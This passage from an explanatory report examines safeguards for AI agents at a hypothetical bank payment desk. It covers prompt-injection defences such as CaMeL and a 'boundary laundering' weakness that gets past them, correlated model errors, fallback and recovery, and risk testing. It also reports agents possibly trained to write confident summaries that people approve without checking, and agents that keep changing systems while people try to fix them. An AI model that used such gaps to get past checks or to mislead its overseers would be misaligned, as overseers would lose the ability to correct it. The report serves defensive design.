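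| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success, five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all of these attacks, and every attack that still succeeded involved boundary laundering. The benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit that weakness, so the 0.2% success rate could be much higher against an attacker who knows about it. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly warn about GPT-5.5's perfect score without protection, because attackers who adapt to a model have beaten every leading model in larger tests.

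On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Extending the protection across agents lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models. Developers also had to describe in advance the format of everything each tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program before it receives any results.

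The payment desk would have the same weakness if the reading agent's record contained a comments field and the proposing agent read the record as part of its instructions. Running CaMeL in both agents would not remove the weakness.

### Redundancy and correlated errors

Suppose the bank adds a second checker because the first misses 10% of wrong records. If the second also misses 10%, and their misses are independent, both miss the same record in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is

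*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the miss rate of each checker and *ρ* is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 if the two checkers always miss the same records. With a correlation of 0.6, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.4%.

The second checker then catches only 36% of the errors the first one missed, although it catches 90% when tested alone. If the desk produces 30 wrong records a week, the first checker lets through three. An independent second checker would reduce that to about one every three weeks, but the correlated one still lets through about two a week.

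Engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simulated missile defence system. Knight and Leveson ran each version on one million test inputs. Individual versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Different programmers had made mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs.

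The experiment refuted the assumption that versions fail independently, but it did not show that a second version is useless. Joint failures were still rare, and taking the majority output of three versions can be more reliable than using one. Students wrote the versions from a shared specification, so the size of the effect may not be the same for other software.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

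Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A bank that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

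The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the correlation in the formula above describes how often they are wrong together. The desk needs both figures if it has two models read the same letter and compares their answers. Suppose each misreads 10% of difficult letters, with a correlation of 0.6. Both are then wrong on 6.4% of them. If they give the same wrong number in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses the error on 3.8% of difficult letters and shows a disagreement on the other 2.6%. Chance agreement should be rare because an account number has far more than three wrong values, but a crossed-out number is such an obvious wrong answer that two models could easily both choose it.

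Correlated errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers to mark other models' work. This overrated weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the strong model had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the strong model. If the bank uses a model to estimate its agents' accuracy, the estimate will probably be too high.

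Checking against a different source of information usually adds more independence than using a different model. A name check doesn't read the letter, so it can't misread the handwriting as the reading agent might. Where two models are the only option, the bank can test both on 1,000 old records with known errors and count how often they miss the same ones. Two models that each miss 100 of these records should both miss about 10 of the same records if their misses are independent, but about 64 if the correlation between their misses is 0.6.

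### The objection that safeguards add complexity and false alarms

Perrow distrusted added safeguards, and some of the new evidence supports him. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. CaMeL alone raised token use to 1.88 times that of the unprotected agent. The researchers then added two models to detect manipulated screens, one that examined screenshots and one that read the page's code. This raised token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent, but one attack that altered pixels in the image still got past both models, even when the researchers made them so cautious that they often flagged harmless pages. The models also struggled to tell fake cookie banners from real ones.

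False alarms are a particular problem when errors are rare. Suppose 30 of the desk's 3,000 weekly records are wrong, and a new check flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The check will flag 27 wrong records and about 149 right ones. A clerk who finds nothing wrong with five out of six flagged records may soon stop looking closely at any of them.

Protection can also help an agent complete its work. In Ma and Schmid's tests, the protected agent completed fewer harmless tasks than the unprotected one, but under attack it completed more of its users' tasks, 57% compared with 47%. An attack often diverts an agent from its task, so blocking the attack can let the agent finish. Protection loses about 9 percentage points without an attack and gains about 9 with one, so the gains would offset the losses only if about half of all tasks were under attack. On these figures, productivity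 alone does not justify the protection. The reason to use it is to prevent harm, such as a stolen payment.

The objection is strongest against extra models that try to recognise errors or attacks, because these need tuning, raise false alarms and may share the weaknesses of the model they check. It is weaker against measures that take something away, such as an agent's permission to send money, since removing a permission adds no new component that could break and no alerts for anyone to judge. Such a measure can still block useful work, but someone will notice and complain. It is much harder to see when repeated false alarms have led a clerk to stop checking alerts carefully.

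### What the payment desk should add first

The measures overlap less than one might expect from how many there are. The table shows what each would do about four problems, including a forged letter, which is easy to overlook. A thief can openly write his own account number in the letter without using prompt injection, and a clerk who carefully types that number will confirm it.

| Measure | Crossed-out number | Hidden instructions | Bad model update | Forged letter |
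|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot approve or send | No effect | Stops direct payment, but not a wrong proposal | No effect on wrong proposals | No effect |
| Record with fixed fields and no comments | No effect | Keeps instructions from the proposing agent | No effect | No effect |
| Clerk types the number from the letter | Catches it | Catches a changed number | Catches wrong numbers one at a time | No effect |
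| Name check on the new number | Misses the payee's own old account | Catches most changed numbers | Catches most wrong numbers | Catches it unless the names match |
| Breaker on mismatches | No effect | No effect on a single case | Stops the agent after about 50 cases | No effect |
| Call to the customer about a new account | Catches it if the account is new | Catches it | Catches it if the account is new | Catches it |

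The bank should start by removing permissions and narrowing the record. These steps take none of the clerks' time, raise no false alarms, and work however badly the model behaves. They do not make the model's proposals more accurate, but they prevent wrong ones from taking effect.

The desk hardly needs CaMeL's planning model. CaMeL is designed for assistants that must plan for a new request each time. The desk follows the same few steps for every letter, so programmers can write the plan once in ordinary software, as most teams interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues did. A fixed program gives the bank the same control over the agent's steps, without the risk of a model writing a poor plan. The bank should still use CaMeL's tags, so that a number from a letter stays marked as untrusted until a clerk confirms it.

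The typing rule and the name check should come next. The typing rule is the only measure in the table that reliably catches the crossed-out number when it belongs to an account the customer has used before. The name check costs almost nothing because the software already exists. The two also complement each other because only one depends on the letter.

Calling customers protects best against forgery, but it takes a lot of time. If 300 corrections a week go to new accounts and each call takes five minutes, the calls take 25 hours a week. The bank could start with the largest payments, and it must use a telephone number already in its files rather than one from the letter.

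The bank can add the breaker after the typing rule has run for a few weeks, because it needs to know the normal rate of mismatches before it can set a threshold. A second AI reader should come last because it is the hardest measure to evaluate, even though it is the easiest to buy. Until the bank has measured how often the two readers make the same mistake, their agreement is not a good reason to let a clerk skip the letter.

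## Designs for fallback, takeover and recovery

When a circuit breaker withdraws the payment desk's agents, about 75 cases an hour keep arriving. Suppose four clerks work there, and each can check and approve 25 of the agents' proposals an hour. Without the agents, the clerks have to read every letter and work out each correction themselves. If that takes 12 minutes a case, the four clerks finish 20 cases an hour. The agents can no longer do harm, but the other 55 cases each hour may miss their due dates.

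### The minimum service

Before anything fails, the bank has to decide which part of the service it will keep going in any circumstances. For the payment desk, this minimum could be sending wages, rent and other payments people depend on on the day they are due, and making no correction until a person has read the letter. The second condition matters because staff under pressure may check less to clear the queue, which would replace late payments with wrong ones.

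A fallback that can handle only a fraction of normal demand needs a rule for which cases wait. On 28 August 2023, software at NATS, Britain's air traffic control service, could not process one valid flight plan, so staff switched to manual processing. The number of plans they could handle fell from an average of about 400 an hour to as few as 60, according to The Independent. Airlines cancelled more than a quarter of the day's flights. BTW Media puts normal demand on a busy day at 700 to 800 plans an hour and reports that NATS had designed the manual procedure for about 60. The fallback therefore worked as intended, but it could handle only 8% to 15% of the normal number of plans.

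NATS also had an automatic backup. The main system shut itself down after confusing two places on the route that shared a name, much as the airliner's computer near Cali had chosen the wrong beacon. In a common-cause failure, the backup took over, tried to process the same flight plan and failed in the same way, as Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK’s air traffic control outage* describes.

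Air traffic managers had a simple rule for what to delay, because an aircraft that has not taken off is safe on the ground. Delaying a rent payment can harm the customer, so the bank's rule has to consider the effect of each delay.

### A ladder of reduced modes

The desk needs several reduced modes, each with a trigger, an owner and a known capacity. The figures below are invented, but a bank could measure its own.

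| Mode | Trigger | Who decides | Cases an hour | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | | | 100 | Nothing |
| One form by hand | Five mismatches in a batch of 100, mostly on one form | Senior clerk on shift | 70 | Cases with the latest due dates |
| Everything by hand | Mismatches on several forms, hidden instructions in a letter, or no model for 15 minutes | Desk manager, or the senior clerk if the manager does not answer within ten minutes | 20, or 35 with three people from complaints | Everything not due today |
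| Hardship payments only | The case software fails too | Head of operations | 8, by telephone and paper | Everything except wages, rent and similar payments |
| Full stop | Money has gone to an account that no clerk approved | Any clerk | 0 | Everything |

Even the mildest step takes a lot of clerks' time. If one insurer's forms make up a tenth of the cases, doing them by hand occupies 1.5 clerks. The remaining 2.5 clerks can approve about 62 other cases an hour, so the total drops to 70 an hour and a backlog slowly builds.

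Any clerk can stop the payments, but only the head of operations can restart them. Similarly, even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Stopping is deliberately easier than restarting because delaying some payments by mistake is less harmful to the bank than risking sending more money to a thief.

The bank can use ordinary software to decide what waits, sorting the queue by the due date and purpose in the original payment order. This information does not come from the letter, so the sorting still works without the agents.

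The manual mode can also keep up for only a limited time. Suppose 25 of the 75 cases that arrive each hour are due the same day, and the other 50 are due three working days later. Seven people working by hand finish 280 cases in an eight-hour day, which covers the 200 urgent ones and 80 others. On the fourth day, however, 160 of the first day's cases are still waiting and have come due. The desk then has 360 cases due that day and can finish only 280. Without the three people from complaints, it would miss due dates on the first day.

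A fallback can also overload whatever takes over the work. About 15 hours before the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, Microsoft Teams switched to a second network gateway, which it shared with the company's email service. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft considers such switches part of normal operations. But nearly 14% of the second gateway's capacity was out of service, and the extra traffic helped trigger a dormant bug. Microsoft's systems then redirected requests from the failed servers to the remaining ones. In less than two hours, over 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The bank takes a smaller risk of this kind when it borrows staff from the complaints team, because late payments will bring in more complaints.

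### How well people take over

The clerks may not reach 20 cases an hour if they have spent a year approving proposals. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. With more automation, people and machines together performed better on average while it worked, but people performed worse when it broke down and they had to do the task themselves. The average rank correlations with the degree of automation were 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for manual performance after a breakdown.

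The loss looked largest when the automation selected the action as well as analysing information. The evidence for this is weak, because only two of the experiments behind it measured manual work after a breakdown. One of them, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, compared three aids for a supervisory control task and found problems with the return to manual work for the most highly automated one. If the result holds, the payment desk's proposing agent threatens the clerks' skill more than its reading agent does. The bank could switch off the proposing agent for some cases so that clerks still practise working out the correction from the record.

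In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to experts in complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. In their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, more automation did not change routine performance and improved the operators' awareness of the situation.

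Their objection to generalising from students is sound, but it doesn't show that experts are safe. Of the experiments with experts that they list, only the one with air traffic controllers has a result for manual work after a breakdown, and it found no effect. The nuclear experiment has no such result. So there is hardly any evidence in this dispute about what would happen at a bank if experienced staff suddenly had to work without a system they use every day.

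Researchers have studied sudden takeovers much more thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to start steering, brake or press a button after an alert or a critical event. The averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

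| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 |

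The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. The effect of experience may matter most to designers, because drivers in many experiments take over several times, while a driver in a real emergency may never have done it before. The laboratory average could therefore be too optimistic.

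An average takeover time is also a poor guide to how the slowest drivers respond. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual drivers can take much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that the analysis measured time, not the quality of the takeover. For example, a driver who brakes after two seconds may not yet have noticed the car behind.

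Drivers therefore need more time than it takes them to react. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and propose this rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

In ten studies that recommended a time budget, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budget left them another 6.00 seconds. The 6.00 seconds is a rough guide at best, because eight of the studies recommended the longest or only budget they had tested, and a longer one might have worked better. But Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. In Tempe, the software stopped trying to avoid the crash 1.2 seconds before impact, which is less than half the average takeover time.

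The same rule applies to clerks, though they work in minutes rather than seconds. Suppose the breaker withdraws the agents at four o'clock, when 40 approved corrections are due to go out at five. The clerks need 15 minutes to find out what has happened and 30 to reread the letters, which leaves a buffer of 15 minutes. If the breaker trips at half past four, they have only 30 minutes for 45 minutes of work. The bank can solve this more easily than a car maker can, because the signal that withdraws the agents can also extend the hold on any payment that isn't due that day.

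### The dispute over agents as first responders

Software companies have to decide whether an AI agent or a person should deal with a failure first. Traditionally, engineers take turns to be on call, and an automatic alarm wakes whoever is on duty. Boris Tane, an engineer who is building a product to replace this arrangement, argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that agents should go first. He says companies set their alarm thresholds high to limit how often they wake engineers, and so ignore weak signals that later become outages, while agents can look at all of them. In his scheme, agents investigate every alarm, close the false ones with a written reason, and either repair the fault or propose a repair. They call an engineer only when they cannot work out the problem, and they hand over the evidence they have gathered. Engineers then spend their time on judgement instead of searching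 logs. Tane also argues that agents now write code so fast that human investigation has become the bottleneck.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of division of labour destroys the ability it depends on, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than people can follow, so people approve requests without reading them closely, and they lose practice at the work, as Bainbridge warned about earlier automation. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat quick approval as a sign of success, they may train agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, and those summaries make people check even less.

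The paper argues against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is still going on. The paper accepts that better explanations and logs help, but argues that they won't solve the problem, because people seldom read every detail and an explanation can itself be wrong. It reviews other people's research and contains no new measurements, so it gives good reasons to expect a decline but does not show how fast it would happen among engineers on call.

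Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, raises a different objection in reply to Tane. He expects agents to repair many faults, but he worries about complex faults that they try and fail to repair. People would then arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and the agents' failed repairs, possibly while fighting agents that keep making changes. Hochstein is predicting such incidents rather than reporting one, though he cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that agents act in ways people do not expect.

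Hochstein's objection to Tane's proposal applies when agents can change the live system by themselves. If they can only propose a change, a person sees it before it takes effect, but then Mitchell and colleagues' objection applies, because that person has to judge a polished repair without having investigated the problem. The participants who handed over work containing a coding agent's silent defects were in much the same position.

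In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how the company uses its own model as the first responder when automated builds and tests fail. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running, and the model traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. This early use does not settle whether a model can be relied on as first responder elsewhere, because the account comes from the model's maker and a stopped test usually does less damage than a failed payment system.

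Suppose a company has 100 incidents a month and its engineers take an hour to fix each one. Agents then take over, fixing 95 of them in ten minutes each and failing on the other five. Total downtime falls unless those five last longer than about 17 hours each on average. But a bad incident can cost far more per hour than a small one, and the engineers who handle it will have had much less practice.

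Tane suggests a two-week trial. The company picks its noisiest alarm, gives an agent read-only access, and has it post a diagnosis before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often an engineer reaches a different diagnosis. The trial is safe and takes few resources, but it is a weak test. If nearly all the alarms are false, an agent that calls every alarm false will look accurate. Engineers who read the agent's diagnosis first may also adopt it.

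A fair comparison would randomly assign real incidents to agents or engineers, starting with those that are easy to reverse, and would include planted faults of a kind the agents had not seen. It would measure how often each made the incident worse and whether the agents called for help before they changed anything. After several months, the engineers in both groups would handle the same difficult fault without AI. If those who had backed up the agents did as well as the others, that would be strong evidence against Mitchell and colleagues' argument. If agents rarely made incidents worse, and stopped when an engineer told them to, the case for Hochstein's concern would be much weaker.

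Until someone runs this comparison, the company can get much of the benefit by letting agents investigate but not repair. LeadDev recommends starting agents in this advisory role, where they receive the same information as the engineers but do not apply fixes. Mitchell and colleagues would also have engineers record their own view before they see the agent's. This takes extra time in the most urgent incidents, since the engineer has to think while the service is down.

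### Restoring a trusted state

Withdrawing an agent does not undo what it has already done. Suppose the supplier updates the model on Monday evening, and the reading agent starts swapping payer and payee on one insurer's forms. A clerk notices on Thursday morning. If the bank restores Wednesday night's backup, it also restores two days of wrong records. Monday afternoon's backup is clean, but restoring it would erase the correct work done since then. The bank therefore has to find out when the fault began, and it will usually do better to repair individual records than to restore everything.

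The bank should also return its agents to a model version it has tested, if the supplier still offers it, and clear any notes the agents have kept about earlier cases. It then has to confirm that every copy of the withdrawn version has stopped, since a copy can be overlooked, as happened at OpenAI after the July attack.

The bank needs a log that links each payment to the letter, the record, the model version and the clerk, so that it can find the decisions that used corrupted output. By Thursday at ten, the desk has handled about 1,350 cases since the update, and rereading them all would take 270 hours. If the log shows which cases used the new version and that insurer's forms, the clerks can start with those, about 135 cases, which would take 27 hours. They should also reread a random 100 of the others, because the fault may also affect other forms. If they find no errors in those 100,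 the error rate among the rest could still be as high as 3%, or about 36 cases.

The bank should order the search by what it can still reverse. It should first hold payments that have not left, then try to recall recent ones, and only then correct old records and any work that staff or agents based on them. If the bank used the bad cases to set the breaker's normal mismatch rate, it would also have to recalculate the threshold.

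### Resuming unfinished work

A restored service may fail again under the work that has piled up, as Microsoft's servers did in November under the surge of waiting traffic. IBTimes UK reports that the usual tools could not quickly reverse a months-old defect, so engineers wrote an update, installed it on groups of servers and let traffic back in gradually. The surge also reached other services. A system that monitors Teams meeting-room equipment became overloaded after the main repair, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down Again?*.

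At the payment desk, a backlog can overload the clerks as it can overload servers. After seven people have worked by hand for a day, 320 cases are waiting. The agents could produce proposals for all of them within minutes, but clerks who receive them all at once will be tempted to approve them quickly. The software should release proposals only as fast as the clerks can check them. If the clerks can handle 25 extra cases an hour, clearing the backlog takes about 13 working hours, so a one-day outage disrupts the desk for more than two and a half days.

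Some of the waiting work may also be finished already. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes a hypothetical hospital purchasing agent that orders supplies just before its connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent's saved record still shows the order as unconfirmed when the connection returns. Ordering again would bring a second shipment, but stopping all orders could leave the hospital without supplies. PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) advises companies to check what an interrupted process has done before restarting it.

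The standard protection is to make an action idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The bank gives each correction a unique number, and the payment system refuses a second payment with the same number. This fails if the agent creates a new number for the same correction when it restarts, or if the payment system deletes old numbers after a day and the outage lasts two days. It also fails if a clerk has already paid the case by hand without using the number. The manual procedure therefore has to record the same numbers as the automatic one, even on paper.

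Before the agents resume, the software should sort their open cases into finished, not started and unknown. Only the payment network's records can show whether an unknown case was finished. Cases that have not started may need a new approval, because the customer may have cancelled the request or closed the account during the outage.

The bank also has to decide for itself when to restart, since the provider knows only that its own service works. After the Microsoft outage, Hamilton's city council in New Zealand kept its online counters closed for a weekend, although the service was returning, and then reopened them one by one after checks. The payment desk could restart in stages, letting the agents first read and draft, then handle one type of form, then the rest. The clerks must be able to reverse each stage. Eurasia Review points out that an override is useless if it relies on the same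 login service as the agent and that service is down.

### What a working fallback costs

These measures cost money even when nothing goes wrong. If each clerk works half a day a month without the agents, the desk completes about 320 fewer cases a month, or 2.5% of its total. Training the three people from complaints for half a day a month takes another 12 hours of staff time. The bank must also pay for a second way to log in, a separately stored list of customers' telephone numbers, and software that can sort the queue without AI, and it may not use any of them for years.

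The case for regular practice is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, along with rotating people between work with and without AI. After only a few months of using AI, experienced Polish doctors found fewer growths on days without it, though researchers dispute the reason. Nobody has measured how much practice would keep a payment clerk competent. Whatever the answer, the half-days also show whether each clerk really finishes five cases an hour. If each manages only three, all seven people can process at most 21 cases an hour by hand, below the 25 that are due the same day.

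A fallback can't be relied on if nobody has timed it with the current staff, if it needs the component that has failed, or if the people it names lack the training or permission to use it. Parts of the British air traffic fallback had some of these weaknesses in 2023. The backup software failed on the same input as the main software, and BTW Media reports that staff at one of the two control centres had not learned to enter complete flight plans. According to Newswav, an interim inquiry found no sign that the organisations involved had ever rehearsed such an incident together.

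If the bank thinks a real fallback costs too much, it can promise a smaller minimum service and tell its customers so. It can also give the agents fewer cases. If the agents handled only half of them, the desk would need about nine clerks instead of four, and those nine could handle 45 cases an hour by hand when the agents fail.

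## Testing and regulating the whole system

Suppose the payment desk's reading agent copies 99% of account numbers correctly, the name check works on every test record, and all the clerks have taken a course on automation bias. The bank still doesn't know how much money the desk will send to the wrong people. The agent's remaining errors may be the ones the name check misses, and the clerks may read less carefully because the agent is usually right.

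Suppose the supplier then improves the model, and the share of wrong records falls from 1% to 0.5%. A benchmark of the model would show that errors had halved. But if the clerks respond by checking less carefully, so that they miss 20% of wrong records instead of 10%, the desk still makes one wrong payment in 1,000.

### Effects between components and companies

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that most evaluations miss such interactions. Auditors tend to test either a foundation model (a general-purpose model that many applications build on) by itself or a finished application from the outside. Neither approach shows how the parts in between affect one another. Neumann and Singh call any such compounding of effects a cascade, even when one failure does not make the next more likely.

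Their example is an invented support chatbot for a company's employees. Someone writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier from an outside supplier uses all this to predict a mental health crisis, the company's server forwards a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The company ends up with a formal report on an employee who was having a bad week. Each step is defensible on its own, and the language model would pass a test because it responded properly to the crisis described in its input.

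Different companies control different steps, and each can usually see and change only its own. They also make changes at different times. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a record of meetings between the Bank of England, other regulators and industry, members noted that financial firms may have little control over their suppliers' updates, which often arrive at short notice. Agents that choose their tools as they work are also harder to test, because they may later use different tools from the ones an auditor tested.

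Neumann and Singh do not measure how often harm arises this way. Testing the finished application would catch some of it. For example, an auditor who sent the chatbot 1,000 ordinary complaints would notice that it filed too many reports. That might be enough to delay the launch, but the auditor would need a record of what passed between the components to determine whether to change the database, the classifier or the plan, and which company should pay for the repair.

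### Multiplying failure, harm and severity

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to connect such tests to a decision about whether to run a system. R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) starts from one kind of failure and a unit of work, such as a single payment correction. The expected loss per unit is

P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm.

The formula is a standard identity in probability. R-BED adds the requirement of separate evidence for each factor. The values below are invented.

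| Factor | Payment desk | Value | Evidence the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | The record contains a wrong account number | 1% | A random sample of records, compared with the original letters |
| Chance of harm, given failure | The money leaves for the wrong account | 10% | Planted errors that pass through every check at normal speed |
| Average severity | Money the bank never gets back, plus the cost of putting things right | $2,000 | Earlier payments that went astray |

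The product is 0.01 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $2 per case, or $6,000 in a week of 3,000 cases. A benchmark could at best help with the first factor.

R-BED requires the bank to account for the uncertainty in these estimates when it makes its decision. Suppose 15 of 1,500 sampled records were wrong and 10 of 100 planted errors went undetected. At 95% confidence, the true rates could be as high as about 1.5% and 16%. If the average loss could be as high as $3,000, the expected loss could reach about $7.20 per case, or $21,600 a week.

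The bank also has to set its limits before it tests. If it had decided to tolerate no more than 12% of wrong records getting through, a test result of 10% would not show that it had met the limit, because the true rate could be 16%. Srivastava would class the claim as unresolved, and an unresolved claim about serious or irreversible harm rules out normal operation. The bank could run the desk under restrictions, but limiting the agents to a twentieth of the cases would not be enough, because it would not protect the customers in those cases. The bank would need a control proven to stop wrong payments in the cases the agents handle.

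Srivastava calculates that showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. At five planted errors a week, the trials would take more than 11 years. A bank that can't demonstrate such a low rate can still reduce the third factor, for example by capping payments to new accounts.

Without evidence that two controls miss different errors, R-BED uses the worst case, in which the share of errors that gets past both equals the smaller of their two miss rates. If the typing rule misses 20% of wrong records and the name check misses 10%, the bank has to assume that 10% get past both, not the 2% found by multiplying the two rates.

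### Harm that the formula leaves out

The formula covers only harm that follows from a failure. Srivastava treats misuse separately, because the number of attacks depends on how well they work. If thieves try ten times a year, succeed twice and take $50,000 with each success, the desk loses $100,000 a year. If word of their success spreads and attempts rise to 100, the desk loses $1 million, although no component has become worse.

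A system can also do harm while everything works as intended. For example, the desk's five o'clock hold makes some rent payments late, but a count of wrong records would not include those payments.

Averages can hide a disaster, so R-BED requires at least one stress scenario for every serious type of harm. If a bad update swaps payer and payee on one insurer's forms, about 135 forms pass through the desk before a clerk notices. If a software change has also switched off both the typing rule and the name check that week, the desk could lose 135 × $2,000 = $270,000, which is 45 times the weekly average. The bank can assess whether it could cope with that loss without knowing how likely it is.

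R-BED credits a safeguard in four stages: it exists, somebody has reviewed its design, tests have shown that it meets its limit, and an independent party has confirmed those tests. A safeguard against serious harm must reach at least the third stage. A clerk's approval therefore doesn't qualify as one until the bank has tested the clerk with planted errors at a realistic workload.

Test results can also become outdated when the system changes. The bank records which components each result depends on, so after a change it repeats only the tests that the change affects. A major update to the reading model would invalidate the measured error rate but not a test of the name check, which doesn't use the model. This works only if the bank knows all the dependencies, which is the assumption that Neumann and Singh question. The bank might list the clerks' catch rate as independent of the model and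 never retest it, even though the clerks had become less careful because the new model made fewer mistakes.

Srivastava says that nobody has yet validated the framework and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. He also points out that his rules check a record, which can satisfy them all and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Older methods of risk analysis, such as fault trees, have a related limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that a fault tree starts from an undesired event the analyst has defined in advance and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Neither a fault tree nor R-BED can quantify the risk of an event nobody has thought of, so the bank also needs tests that can reveal failures it didn't anticipate.

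### Deliberate faults in live systems

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a live service to see whether the service keeps working. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours. Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of films starting per second. They predict that it will stay steady during a particular fault, introduce the fault for a small share of the traffic, and stop the experiment if the measure falls too far.

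At the payment desk, engineers could cut the connection to the model provider for 5% of cases on a quiet day. They might predict that the software will send those cases to the clerks within a minute. The experiment could reveal that the software keeps retrying the dead connection, that the manual screen needs the same login service as the agents, or that the alarm goes to someone who no longer works there. A model benchmark can't reveal any of this because it includes no queue, login service or staff. Injecting faults into groups of agents in a laboratory is a more realistic test, but the laboratory contains only the connections that the researchers built.

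The method suits outages better than silent failures. Engineers can restore a connection in seconds, but they can't make real payments incorrectly as an experiment, so the bank still needs planted errors to test for silent failures.

Some operators can't safely experiment on a live service. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) observe that research often assumes that systems can be tested offline and models can be inspected, while operators run services that never stop, use suppliers' models they can't inspect, and have little time for testing. A power company would have to run most such experiments on a copy of its system, which is safer but probably lacks the forgotten connections that make live experiments informative.

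*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents in working systems into 23 types of failure, according to which components were interacting. In controlled fault-injection tests, combining circuit breakers, checks on output quality and isolation of components reduced the average recovery time by 71%. That is encouraging for outages, but recovery time does not measure how much harm a fault does before anyone notices it, which matters more at the payment desk.

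### Exercises for staff

An exercise tests whether people will follow the plan. For example, an organiser could tell the payment desk at 3:40 on a Friday afternoon that one insurer's records have been wrong since Monday and that the manager is on a plane. Observers would time how long the senior clerk takes to stop the agents and note whether anyone extends the hold on the payments due out at five. The exercise can reveal that a clerk has the authority to stop payments but is afraid to use it.

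Companies more often test AI by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Slides by Carnegie Mellon University (2026) cite research that found two faults in red teaming of generative AI: testers attack the model instead of the system around it, and they don't connect their findings to real harm. The slides propose wargames based on a security version of STPA, so that players begin with the losses the organisation must prevent. Getting the reading agent to write something offensive reveals a weakness in the model, while getting $50,000 out of the bank reveals a weakness in the bank, which a red team may be able to find without fooling the model.

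The Bank of England already runs tests of the second kind. In its CBEST programme, specialists attack financial firms' systems using real attackers' methods. According to the polemical blog post *Agents of Change, Indeed*, the results show that firms still struggle with basics such as passwords. This is relevant to AI too, because a thief with a clerk's password can approve a payment without manipulating an agent.

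People in an exercise know that no customer will lose money, so they may be quicker to stop the agents than they would be on a real working day. An exercise is therefore better at showing that a plan can't work than that it will.

### Stress tests for a whole sector

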